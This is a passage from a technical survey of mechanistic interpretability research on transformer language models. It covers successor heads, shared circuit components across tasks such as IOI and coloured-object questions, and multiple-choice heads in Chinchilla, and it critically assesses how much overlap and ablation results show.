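### The 2023 scan

*Successor Heads* calculated successor scores for the heads of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, and found heads above its 50% threshold in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Such heads are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next-best head.

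Some models have no successor heads. GPT-2 Large has no head above the threshold, but GPT-2 XL, a larger model with the same architecture, does. Size and architecture therefore don't determine whether a successor head forms. If GPT-2 Large continues series as well as GPT-2 XL, a model can learn to continue series without concentrating that ability in one head.

The score is lenient because a head passes on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, even if it raises thousands of unrelated words by a larger amount. Lan and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the next item had to be among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary. L9H1 passed for most numerals and 91% of number words, but it did not produce months. Given "August", its top three tokens were "eighth", "ninth" and a fragment of "eighth". For 31% of month inputs, its top five included the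 next ordinal, such as "third" for "February", which no other head in GPT-2 Small ever did. L9H1 could still pass the lenient test on months, because that test compares months only with other months.

#### What the models have in common

The researchers present their scan as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that networks of different designs and sizes form common internal representations. The score alone can't establish this, because it selects heads whose tables have large values one step below the diagonal, and such heads will share that pattern however they work. All these models also learned from text full of dates and numbered lists, which would encourage the same behaviour in each.

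Better evidence comes from the mod-10 features, the directions that group numbers by their last digit. "Successor Heads" reports the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B and in a version of GPT-2 Medium that Stanford retrained, without any change to the autoencoder's settings. The paper concludes that successor heads use similar features in all cases, but its evidence covers only the models it shows. Llama-2 is a difficult case because it splits "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". Since it also splits 17 and 27 into digits, a feature that groups them with 7 would be of little use.

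Roman numerals, which do not count towards the score, are a further test. The best heads in all the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters scored highly on them, but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that successor heads, name movers and copy suppression heads each emerge after a similar number of training tokens in models of different sizes. *Successor Heads* found no sudden change during training of the kind that accompanies induction heads.

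### What L12H0 does in ordinary text

To find out what a successor head does outside prepared prompts, the researchers took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the collection of text on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. This gave them about 65,000 next-token predictions by Pythia-1.4B. For each one, they mean-ablated L12H0's direct contribution to the logits. They then looked for two kinds of cases:

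- **Winning cases.** Removing L12H0 lowers the logit of the correct next token more than removing any other head does.
- **Loss-reducing cases.** Removing L12H0 increases the model's loss on that prediction, so the head was helping.

After examining these cases, the researchers defined four behaviours. They counted a case as succession if the correct next token came immediately after one of the five tokens the head attended to most in a series such as numbers or ordinals. For example, the head helped to predict "15" after "14- and", and "third" after a sentence that mentioned the second round. A case was greater-than if the correct token came later in a series than one of those five tokens but wasn't the next item, and copying if the correct token was itself one of the five. The fourth behaviour was completing an acronym, as in "Microsoft Test Manager (", where the next token is "MT".

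Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total loss reduction. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together accounted for about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. The researchers repeated the analysis with other kinds of ablation. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on a random piece of text. The total effect includes the head's effects through later components.

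| Share of the loss reduction | Direct effect, mean ablation | Direct effect, resampling | Total effect, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | 38.2% | 33% | 27% |
| Acronyms, greater-than and copying | 33.1% | 32% | 26.6% |
| None of these | 28.7% | 35% | 46.4% |

With resampling, acronyms and copying each had an 11% share, and greater-than had 10%. Succession was the largest category in all three analyses, but its share was always below half. When the researchers counted the head's full effect, including its influence on later components, almost half of the benefit was unexplained.

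These percentages are not comparable with the 76.9% for copy suppression in L10H7, which measures how well a description reproduces a head's effect on all predictions, helpful or not. The figures for L12H0 cover only cases where the head helps, and the researchers sorted those cases by the text and the head's attention. A case counts as succession if "14" is among the attended tokens and "15" comes next, even if the head made "15" more likely for some other reason. The researchers also wrote the categories after looking at such cases, which probably makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new text.

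### The acronym job

Completing "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (" has no obvious connection to counting. The researchers required the last letter of the acronym to match the first letter of the token to which L12H0 attended most. In one of their examples, the acronym is "OSD" and the head attends to "Defense". A head that both completes acronyms and increments numbers is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs. They considered L12H0 the cleanest example of this found in a language model up to that point.

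They were also surprised by the combination, because succession and acronyms can come up in the same place. For example, "the First Limited Corporation" might be followed later in a text by "Second" or by "FLC". A component that does two jobs would cause less confusion if the two never came up together.

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that produce acronyms. They built 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", where the model should produce "W", "V" and "Z" in turn. They used unusual combinations of nouns so that the model could not rely on memorised acronyms. On average, GPT-2 Small gave the right letter a logit 2.22 higher than the highest-scoring wrong letter.

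The circuit García-Carrasco and colleagues found has eight heads. Four of them, which they call letter movers (L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4), attend to the capital letter of the word whose initial is needed and copy it. Analysis of the heads' weights indicates that together they turn a capital letter preceded by a space into the same letter without the space. The other four heads pass along information about the earlier words. When the researchers mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at its normal level or rose slightly.

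L9H1, the successor head in GPT-2 Small, is not among the eight. Its absence may not tell us whether successor heads generally handle acronyms, because the two studies tested different things. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose only nouns that GPT-2 splits after the first letter, so that "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane", and the model only has to find the letter and copy it. When a word like "Defense" is a single token, a head has to get from the whole word to its initial. L12H0's role in producing acronyms may depend on that conversion, which the GPT-2 prompts never required. Nobody has yet shown from the weights of L12H0 how it produces acronyms.

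### Numbered lists

In the Pile analysis, the researchers took cases where L12H0 helps and examined what they involve. They also started from text that requires incrementing and tested whether L12H0 does it. They collected 64 passages with numbered items, such as a list that has reached "6.", a footnote "[^2]" or a clause marked "(i)", each stopping just before the next label. L12H0 was the winning head on all 64.

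The researchers take this as evidence that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. The result does show that no other head in Pythia-1.4B makes a larger direct contribution to the right label, but several may contribute nearly as much. The experiment also measures only direct effects, which leaves out any self-repair by later components. Showing that the head is necessary would require removing it and counting how often the model then gets the label wrong.

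Another of their experiments has a similar gap. They applied the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, to the residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. It predicted the next item of a series less than 1% of the time and instead gave common phrases, such as "first time" and "Sunday morning", which shows that the answer is not yet available at that point. They conclude that the successor head is critical, but the many other components after the first layer could also supply it.

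### The heads that digits, words and months share

Lan and colleagues came closer to a test of necessity in GPT-2 Small. They looked for circuits for series of digits, number words and months. Starting with the whole model, they mean-ablated one component at a time and kept it ablated if the logit difference stayed above 80% of normal. They then removed each important head from the finished circuit and, separately, from the whole model. The table shows how much of the logit difference was lost in each case.

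| Head | Digits: circuit / full model | Number words: circuit / full model | Months: circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| L1H5 | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
| L4H4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| L7H11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| L9H1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

L0H1, L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1 matter in all three circuits, while L1H5 matters only for digits and number words. However, removing L9H1, a successor head, from the full model reduces the logit difference on digits by only 9%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned backup routes for digits, which take over when the main ones fail.

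They also proposed a role for each head. L1H5 attends from one member of a series to others of the same type. L4H4 does this only when the members are in order. When they mixed shuffled digits with months in their usual sequence, months attended to months but digits did not attend to digits. L7H11 carries the result to the final position, where L9H1 attends to the latest item.

Some of the overlap may come from the prompts. Lan and colleagues used the same sentences for every series and changed only the items, as in "Ham was bought in February" and "Ham was bought in 2". L0H1 is a duplicate token head and probably responds to the repeated wording. They acknowledge that this head does not seem specific to series. The evidence that the model treats months and numbers alike therefore comes mainly from L4H4 and L9H1.

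The circuits are not interchangeable either. Lan and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model ablated:

| Circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The number word circuit works well on all three tasks because it contains nearly all of the digit circuit. The month circuit does badly on numbers, although it shares the four most important heads. The IOI circuit makes the model rank the wrong answer above the right one on all three tasks, so the sharing isn't just a matter of any circuit working on any task.

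#### Similar heads in Llama-2

In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, Lan and colleagues found three that matter for all three series. L5H25 behaves like L4H4, L20H17 behaves like L9H1, and L16H0 has no clear role. Removing L20H17 from the circuits reduced the logit difference by 57% on digits, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Its successor score was only 33%, but that was on the stricter test, and L20H17 was one of only twelve heads in the model that produced a next item.

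They then checked whether these parts affect arithmetic. Removing all 80 to 90 heads of a series circuit made the model fail on at least 92% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it had previously completed. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. Circuits this large probably include many heads necessary for almost any task, so the result is weak evidence about succession.

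A smaller intervention is more informative. Lan and colleagues removed only L5H25, L16H0 and L20H17 and asked the model questions such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" Its answer to this one changed from May to November. Across 43 such questions, the model lost 37% of its correct answers, compared with 13% when they removed three random heads. On 41 questions about dates, the figures were 24% and 9%. The researchers call this relatively weak evidence.

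### Heads with the expected attention pattern

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026) tests whether researchers can find a circuit in a new model by looking for heads that attend to the right places. It covers three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. For each task, the study took the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern and mean-ablated them together. As a control, it removed five random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times.

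The series prompts were bare lists of five days, months, ordinals or numbers, so the latest item was the current token. The study looked for heads that attend from this token to itself. Before ablation, the three models completed 76% to 81% of the 118 series correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average of the random controls in brackets.

| Expected pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
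|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |
| Greater-than | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| IOI, name mover | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| IOI, S-inhibition | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

The clearest success was the greater-than task in Pythia 1B, where the selected heads accounted for most of the model's ability and random heads accounted for none of it. The name mover pattern worked in OLMoE, and the S-inhibition pattern worked in the other two models. Elsewhere, heads with the expected attention pattern often had little effect on accuracy, and removing the name mover candidates in Pythia 1B slightly improved accuracy.

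Accuracy alone can also miss the effect of removing heads. Removing the greater-than heads in OLMo 1B hardly changed its accuracy, but the average gap between the logits of valid and invalid years fell from 5.0 to about 3.0. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, although the model still usually chose the right name.

Selecting heads by the successor pattern revealed no clear circuit for series in any of the three models. In OLMo 1B, all five selected heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads greatly harms performance. In Pythia 1B, the random controls ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73. An earlier control used a single random selection and lost only 3 points, which made the selected heads look far more special than they were. Removing previous-token heads led to a loss of 28 points in Pythia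 1B and 58 in OLMoE, so in OLMoE those heads matter more for series than the successor-pattern heads.

This casts doubt on finding successor heads by their attention, but it is only weak evidence that the heads are absent, because the study did not calculate successor scores. According to *Successor Heads*, the best head in every Pythia model of this size or larger scores well on Roman numerals, so Pythia 1B probably has a successor head whose attention pattern doesn't distinguish it from the other heads.

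There is also reason for caution about the study's own measurements, because it reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Its prompts or scoring must differ from theirs in some important way. This is less of a problem for comparisons within each of the three larger models, since all three preferred the right name on nearly every prompt.

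### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in the June 2026 study are from 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no published scan for successor heads in newer models. The term's meaning has also started to shift. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026), a study of how models learn to count, uses "successor-like" for attention from each character in a written-out chain of reasoning to the separator just before it, and states that this does not assume the head increments anything.

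Repeating the 2023 scan on a recent open model would require only its weights and a few hundred tokens. For models that split numbers into digits, as Llama-2 does, the scan would have to rely mostly on words, months and letters, and the mod-10 features explain letters least well.

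## Do circuits for different tasks share the same parts?

Lan and colleagues compared tasks that differed only in the series, so some overlap between their circuits was likely. Comparing two tasks with different wording and grammar is a harder test of whether circuits share parts.

### Names and colours

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. Each prompt contains one solved example and then a new question, which might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil. The researchers built 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours, and used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does badly on this task. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours in the final question, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

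The researchers first used path patching to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then applied the same method to the colour prompts. The colour circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before.
2. Three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the final position to "pencil" and the word "color", and add information about them to the stream there.
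3. Mover heads use this information to attend to one of the three colours, and copy it.

The two circuits differ most in the second step. Inhibition heads make the movers attend less to the repeated name on IOI prompts, while content gatherers make them attend more to the colour of the repeated object on colour prompts. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

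With the top 2% of heads counted at each stage of the search, the two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, which gives the reported overlap of 78%. The IOI circuit's 29 heads are the shared 25 plus three inhibition heads and the negative mover head 19.1, while the colour circuit's 28 are the shared 25 plus the three content gatherers.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads. If someone drew a set of 29 heads and a separate set of 28 at random, the expected number in common would be

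$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1.$$

The actual overlap of 25 heads is about twelve times the number expected from random draws, so chance alone certainly doesn't explain it. But random draws give every head an equal chance of being in a circuit, which makes 25 look more surprising than it is. Some heads may matter for almost any text, while others may hardly matter for any. If only 60 heads ever have a large effect on prompts of this kind, the expected overlap is 29 × 28 / 60, or 13.5. The search method narrows the choice further because it selects heads that affect the output directly, and those tend to be in the later layers.

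A better baseline is the overlap between IOI and a task that has little to do with it. Merullo and colleagues traced two such circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for the greater-than task and one for completing sentences like "The capital of France is". They reported low overlap with IOI, 3 of 18 components for greater-than and 4 of 16 for capitals. However, these totals include feed-forward layers, which the researchers had left out of their count for IOI and colours. The picture changes if only heads count:

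| Circuit | Heads in it | Also in the IOI circuit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 28 | 25 (89%) | 2.1 |
| Capitals | 7 | 4 (57%) | 0.5 |
| Greater-than | 9 | 3 (33%) | 0.7 |

Even the unrelated circuits share heads with IOI at four to eight times the chance rate. At those rates, a circuit of 28 heads would share 9 to 16 with IOI. The colour task's circuit shares more than that, but the difference is much smaller than the comparison with the 2.1 heads expected by chance suggests. This estimate is rough because it relies on two small circuits.

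When the researchers chose the colour task, they already knew it from earlier work and had noticed that it calls for a strategy like the one in the IOI circuit, which picks one item from a list of candidates. The 78% is therefore an estimate of how much two tasks share when someone expects them to be alike, and it can't be extended to tasks in general.

The figure also depends on how researchers define overlap. Dividing the shared heads by all the heads in either circuit (the Jaccard index) gives 25/32, or 78%. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit gives 25/28, or 89%. The Jaccard index is lower when the circuits differ in size, so it can be low even if a small circuit lies entirely inside a large one.

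### Forcing four heads to attend to the wrong colours

The inhibition heads are active on the colour prompts too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their output with its value on another prompt improved the model's answers slightly, raising the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Head 19.1 is mostly inactive on the colour prompts.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads have the same function on both tasks, they should help once they attend to the right places. They forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

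The researchers had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend. The model always picks one of three colours, so marking two as wrong reveals the right one. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that GPT-2 Medium could solve the task with these heads, and in normal use it evidently doesn't. The effect on the later mover heads is better evidence. If the inhibition heads work as they do in IOI, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7 points on average, their attention to the right one rose by 2.7, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers had not intervened on the mover heads directly, so the link between inhibition heads and mover heads seems to work the same way for colours as for names.

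The researchers speculate that the model doesn't use this link by itself because the information about which object the question concerns may not be ready early enough for the inhibition heads. The content gatherers work in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

The overlap became harder to find in larger versions of GPT-2. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved similarly on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so different tasks may use different heads for it. Counting shared heads would then miss a function that the tasks share.

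### All the same heads, but a different procedure

The three-step procedure that researchers inferred from the IOI circuit removes any name that occurs twice, so it fails when both names do. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. In a second variant, they added another sentence about Mary, so her name occurred three times.

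They measured the logit difference for the full model and for the original 26-head circuit, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model does worse as Mary's name is repeated, but the circuit's performance hardly changes, and on the third kind of prompt its logit difference is more than twice the model's. This is an artefact of the ablation. The original circuit includes the connections through which the duplicate token heads receive the second "John", but not those for a second "Mary", because the original prompts never had one. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore also removes the information that Mary is repeated. The circuit detects only the repeated "John"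 and suppresses it, which happens to give the right answer every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

They then searched for the circuits that the model actually uses on the new prompts. Both circuits contained all 26 original heads and no others. The circuit for prompts with two Marys added 10 connections to the original 110, so 92% of its connections came from the original circuit. The circuit for three Marys added 20, so 85% did. The method partly explains this overlap, because the researchers started with the original circuit and restored connections to it. But they also used path patching to look for new name movers and inhibition heads and found none, which is independent evidence that at least those heads stay the same.

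The head overlap is 100%, yet the three-step procedure fails on these prompts. When Mary appears twice, the model's behavior depends on the order of the names. Its logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did, and the researchers traced this at least partly to head 2.2, a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Finding the same heads in two circuits shows where the computation takes place, but researchers still have to work out separately what it is.

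### Parts that every task needs

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found that similar string-editing operations had overlapping circuits, and that they could combine circuits to represent more complex operations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that these results, including the ones on IOI and on series, can't show whether the tasks share an algorithm or the shared parts are ones that the model needs for everything.

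To separate these, they compared six mostly unrelated tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, were used to estimate how much each head and feed-forward block affects the right answer on each of 1,000 examples of a task. Testing every component separately would take too long, so both methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The top 10% of components formed the circuit for that example. A component belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

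If a circuit is specific to its task, ablating it should harm that task more than ablating the circuit of another task would. The researchers therefore defined a specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate the circuit of task $B$, the gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

They repeated everything with the individual neurons of the feed-forward blocks in place of whole components.

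| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of the same task, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on the task nearly as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to the task, but two examples of the same task have few neurons in common. In one of the models, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons gave about the same result.

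#### Why the component circuits overlap so much

Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of the components would have an overlap of about 0.05. That baseline is clearly wrong here, because the method strongly favours feed-forward blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks, and an example's circuit contains 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so two circuits made only of blocks would overlap by at least about 85% even if the tasks had nothing in common.

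This also weakens the specificity test. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for each addition problem contained all 28 of the model's feed-forward blocks, so ablating the addition circuit removes them all. Wang and colleagues had found that removing all of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layers after the first makes it rank the wrong name above the correct one on IOI prompts. An ablation that leaves a model unable to do any task will produce a specificity gap near zero whatever the circuits are. A fair random control is also impossible in Gemma, because a circuit with 24 of the 26 blocks leaves only two for the control to use. RelP selects fewer blocks in the Gemma models, where it gave a gap of about 13 points.

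The choice of method affected the overlap between circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. An overlap score therefore means little unless the same method produced both circuits and researchers know how much that method's circuits overlap on unrelated tasks.

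Li and Subramani also separated each pair of circuits into the parts they share and the parts that only one has. Ablating the shared parts usually caused the largest loss. Ablating the parts found in only one circuit generally harmed other tasks as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was an exception, because ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

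#### The 17 parts that six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen are feed-forward blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads, out of 672. Heads made up between 51% and 74% of each task's circuit, so most of the heads in these circuits must be used for some of the tasks and not others.

The researchers recorded where the three shared heads attend from the final position, using 16 prompts per task:

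- **L4H10** gives 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which usually means that a head is contributing little.
- **L15H18** gives 74% to the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the model's heads do. Much of this goes to the words that matter, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI.
- **L9H21** divides its attention between the beginning and the body. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

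Head L15H18 looks most like a general mechanism, perhaps one that collects the relevant items from a prompt. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers examined only the head's attention, not what it adds to the residual stream. In the tests on Pythia and OLMo models, heads with the expected attention pattern were often unimportant.

IOI and the colour task share 25 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. The feed-forward blocks can't explain this overlap, because the count excluded them. The wider objection, that the shared parts may matter for many unrelated tasks, still applies. To answer it, researchers would have to ablate the 25 heads and measure the damage on tasks that don't involve choosing from a list.

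### Circuits that look different and work the same

Overlap can also be misleadingly low. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again. The model should copy the target, a task that induction heads perform. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training data and added a mixed condition that samples words in proportion to that frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition from fresh samples of words, for a total of 75 circuits.

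The comparison covers connections between components instead of the components themselves. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, and its last column gives the overlap expected from random circuits of the same average size.

| Model | Same band, new sample | Different bands | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
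| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. This difference alone doesn't show that a model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, running the same search on a new sample from the same band produces a circuit that shares only about 56% of its connections with the first. The search removes connections one at a time if the model can do without them, so when several routes are equivalent, it can remove any one of them. Which route survives may depend on small chance differences between samples.

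Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences matter. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one word-frequency band. The added connections helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own, which suggests they are not very specialized. Their average benefit on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit on their own band, depending on the model. The connections common to most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

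The stable part consists largely of two already known types of head, previous-token heads and induction heads. In the standard copying mechanism, previous-token heads supply information to induction heads, and between 85% and 100% of the connections in this mechanism were in the circuits for every condition. The connections found in only one band came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

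A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two different mechanisms. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and another required a memorised answer. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts, the same tests detected a difference in both structure and function. The frequency result comes from a narrow copying task, though a smaller study of subject-verb agreement had a similar result.

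The researchers caution that most earlier comparisons of circuits, including the one between IOI and coloured objects, counted whole components. When they kept all the outgoing connections of the components in their own circuits, instead of only the selected ones, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 points. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, and circuits that differ in nearly half of their connections can still do the same thing.

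Similar computations can also occur across languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), whose work Makou and colleagues review, found consistent circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. The same direction in the residual stream represents grammatical number in both languages. This finding is more informative than a count of shared heads because it identifies the information the two circuits share.

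### What a shared head might be

A head can appear in the circuits for two tasks for several reasons, and different experiments are needed to tell them apart:

| The shared head is | Ablating it harms | What it does in the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A general mechanism | Tasks that need its operation, but few others | The same operation |
| Needed by every computation | Nearly all tasks | Often nothing specific to either task |
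| A head with several jobs | Tasks that need any of those jobs | Different operations |

The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium are the best candidates for a general mechanism among the heads in these studies. They copy names in one task and colours in the other, and in both they respond to the inhibition heads as expected. Successor head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B would fit the last row, because it increments numbers and completes acronyms.

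The capitals task shows how hard it can be to decide between the first and last rows. Four of the mover heads that copy names and colours also attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris", which is not in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found that the heads' output depends on earlier feed-forward layers, which work on the stream at the position of "France". Those layers may already have added "Paris" there, in which case the heads are still only copying. The OV tables offer a way to check. If a head's OV matrix turns the effective embedding of "France" into a higher score for "France", it is probably a copying head that depends on other layers for the capital. If the matrix raises the score of "Paris" directly, the head has learned something about capitals as well.

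## Where were other general mechanisms first found?

Researchers came across copy suppression and successor heads while each time studying one narrow kind of prompt. Other mechanisms that may be general have different histories. The table sorts ten cases by where the research started and gives the best evidence that each component does the same thing elsewhere.

| Starting point | Mechanism | First setting | Evidence of breadth |
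|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | Copy suppression | Sentences with two names, GPT-2 Small, 2022 | Most of one head's effect on web text |
| One behaviour | Successor heads | Days of the week, GPT-2 Small, 2023 | Weights of many models |
| One behaviour | Content gatherer heads | Multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla, 2023 | Similar heads in GPT-2 Medium on a colour puzzle |
| One behaviour | Correct-letter heads | Multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla, 2023 | Partial success with other letters |
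| One behaviour | Same-category head L1H5 | Number series, GPT-2 Small, 2023 | Attention scores for the whole vocabulary |
| One behaviour | Retrieval heads | Finding one sentence in a long text, 2024 | Questions about documents, written-out reasoning |
| Many tasks | Function-vector heads | Over 40 tasks taught by example, 2023 | New prompt formats, models of 6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Three tasks | First-token direction in L9H6 | GPT-2 Small, 2025 | Similar directions in other heads of the model |
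| Small models | Induction heads | Two-layer attention-only models, 2021 | Random tokens, many large models |
| Weights | Identity head L4H7 as a hub | GPT-2 Small, 2026 | Similar heads in BLOOM-560M |

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on models like GPT-2 Small still work on the much larger Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They needed a task with simple steps that only a large model can do, so they used multiple-choice questions, in which the model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla gave the right letter 26% of the time, about the level of guessing, while the 70-billion version did so 68% of the time.

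Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit relative to the other three letters. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Among them were the correct-letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Tracing backwards, they found content gatherer heads, chiefly L24H18, which attend from the end of the prompt to the *text* of the right option. The output of these heads influences where the correct-letter heads attend.

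A correct-letter head might select "the third item in the list" or simply "C". To test this, Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, the fewest that can keep four letters equally far apart. This did not hurt performance on normal questions. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and these heads seemed not to contribute. The heads therefore partly use position in the list, but also depend on the particular letters.

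The same heads contributed most to the model's answers on an artificial task of choosing the option that matches a given word. Lieberum and colleagues did not study the heads on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that the heads might do something more general there.

The evidence for content gatherers comes from a second model. Merullo and colleagues reused the name for three heads in GPT-2 Medium because their role in the colour puzzle was "qualitatively similar". The heads in Chinchilla attend to the text of the right answer, while those in GPT-2 Medium attend to the object in the question. Both sets bring information to the final position that directs the attention of later heads, but many heads might fit that loose description.

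The Chinchilla study also found components that consistently lowered the right letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues omitted them when calculating the 80%. They found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and guessed that later parts of the model weaken logits that are too strong. The right letter always appears earlier in a multiple-choice prompt, so a copy suppression head would lower its logit, but nobody seems to have checked whether any of these components is one.

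### Retrieval heads

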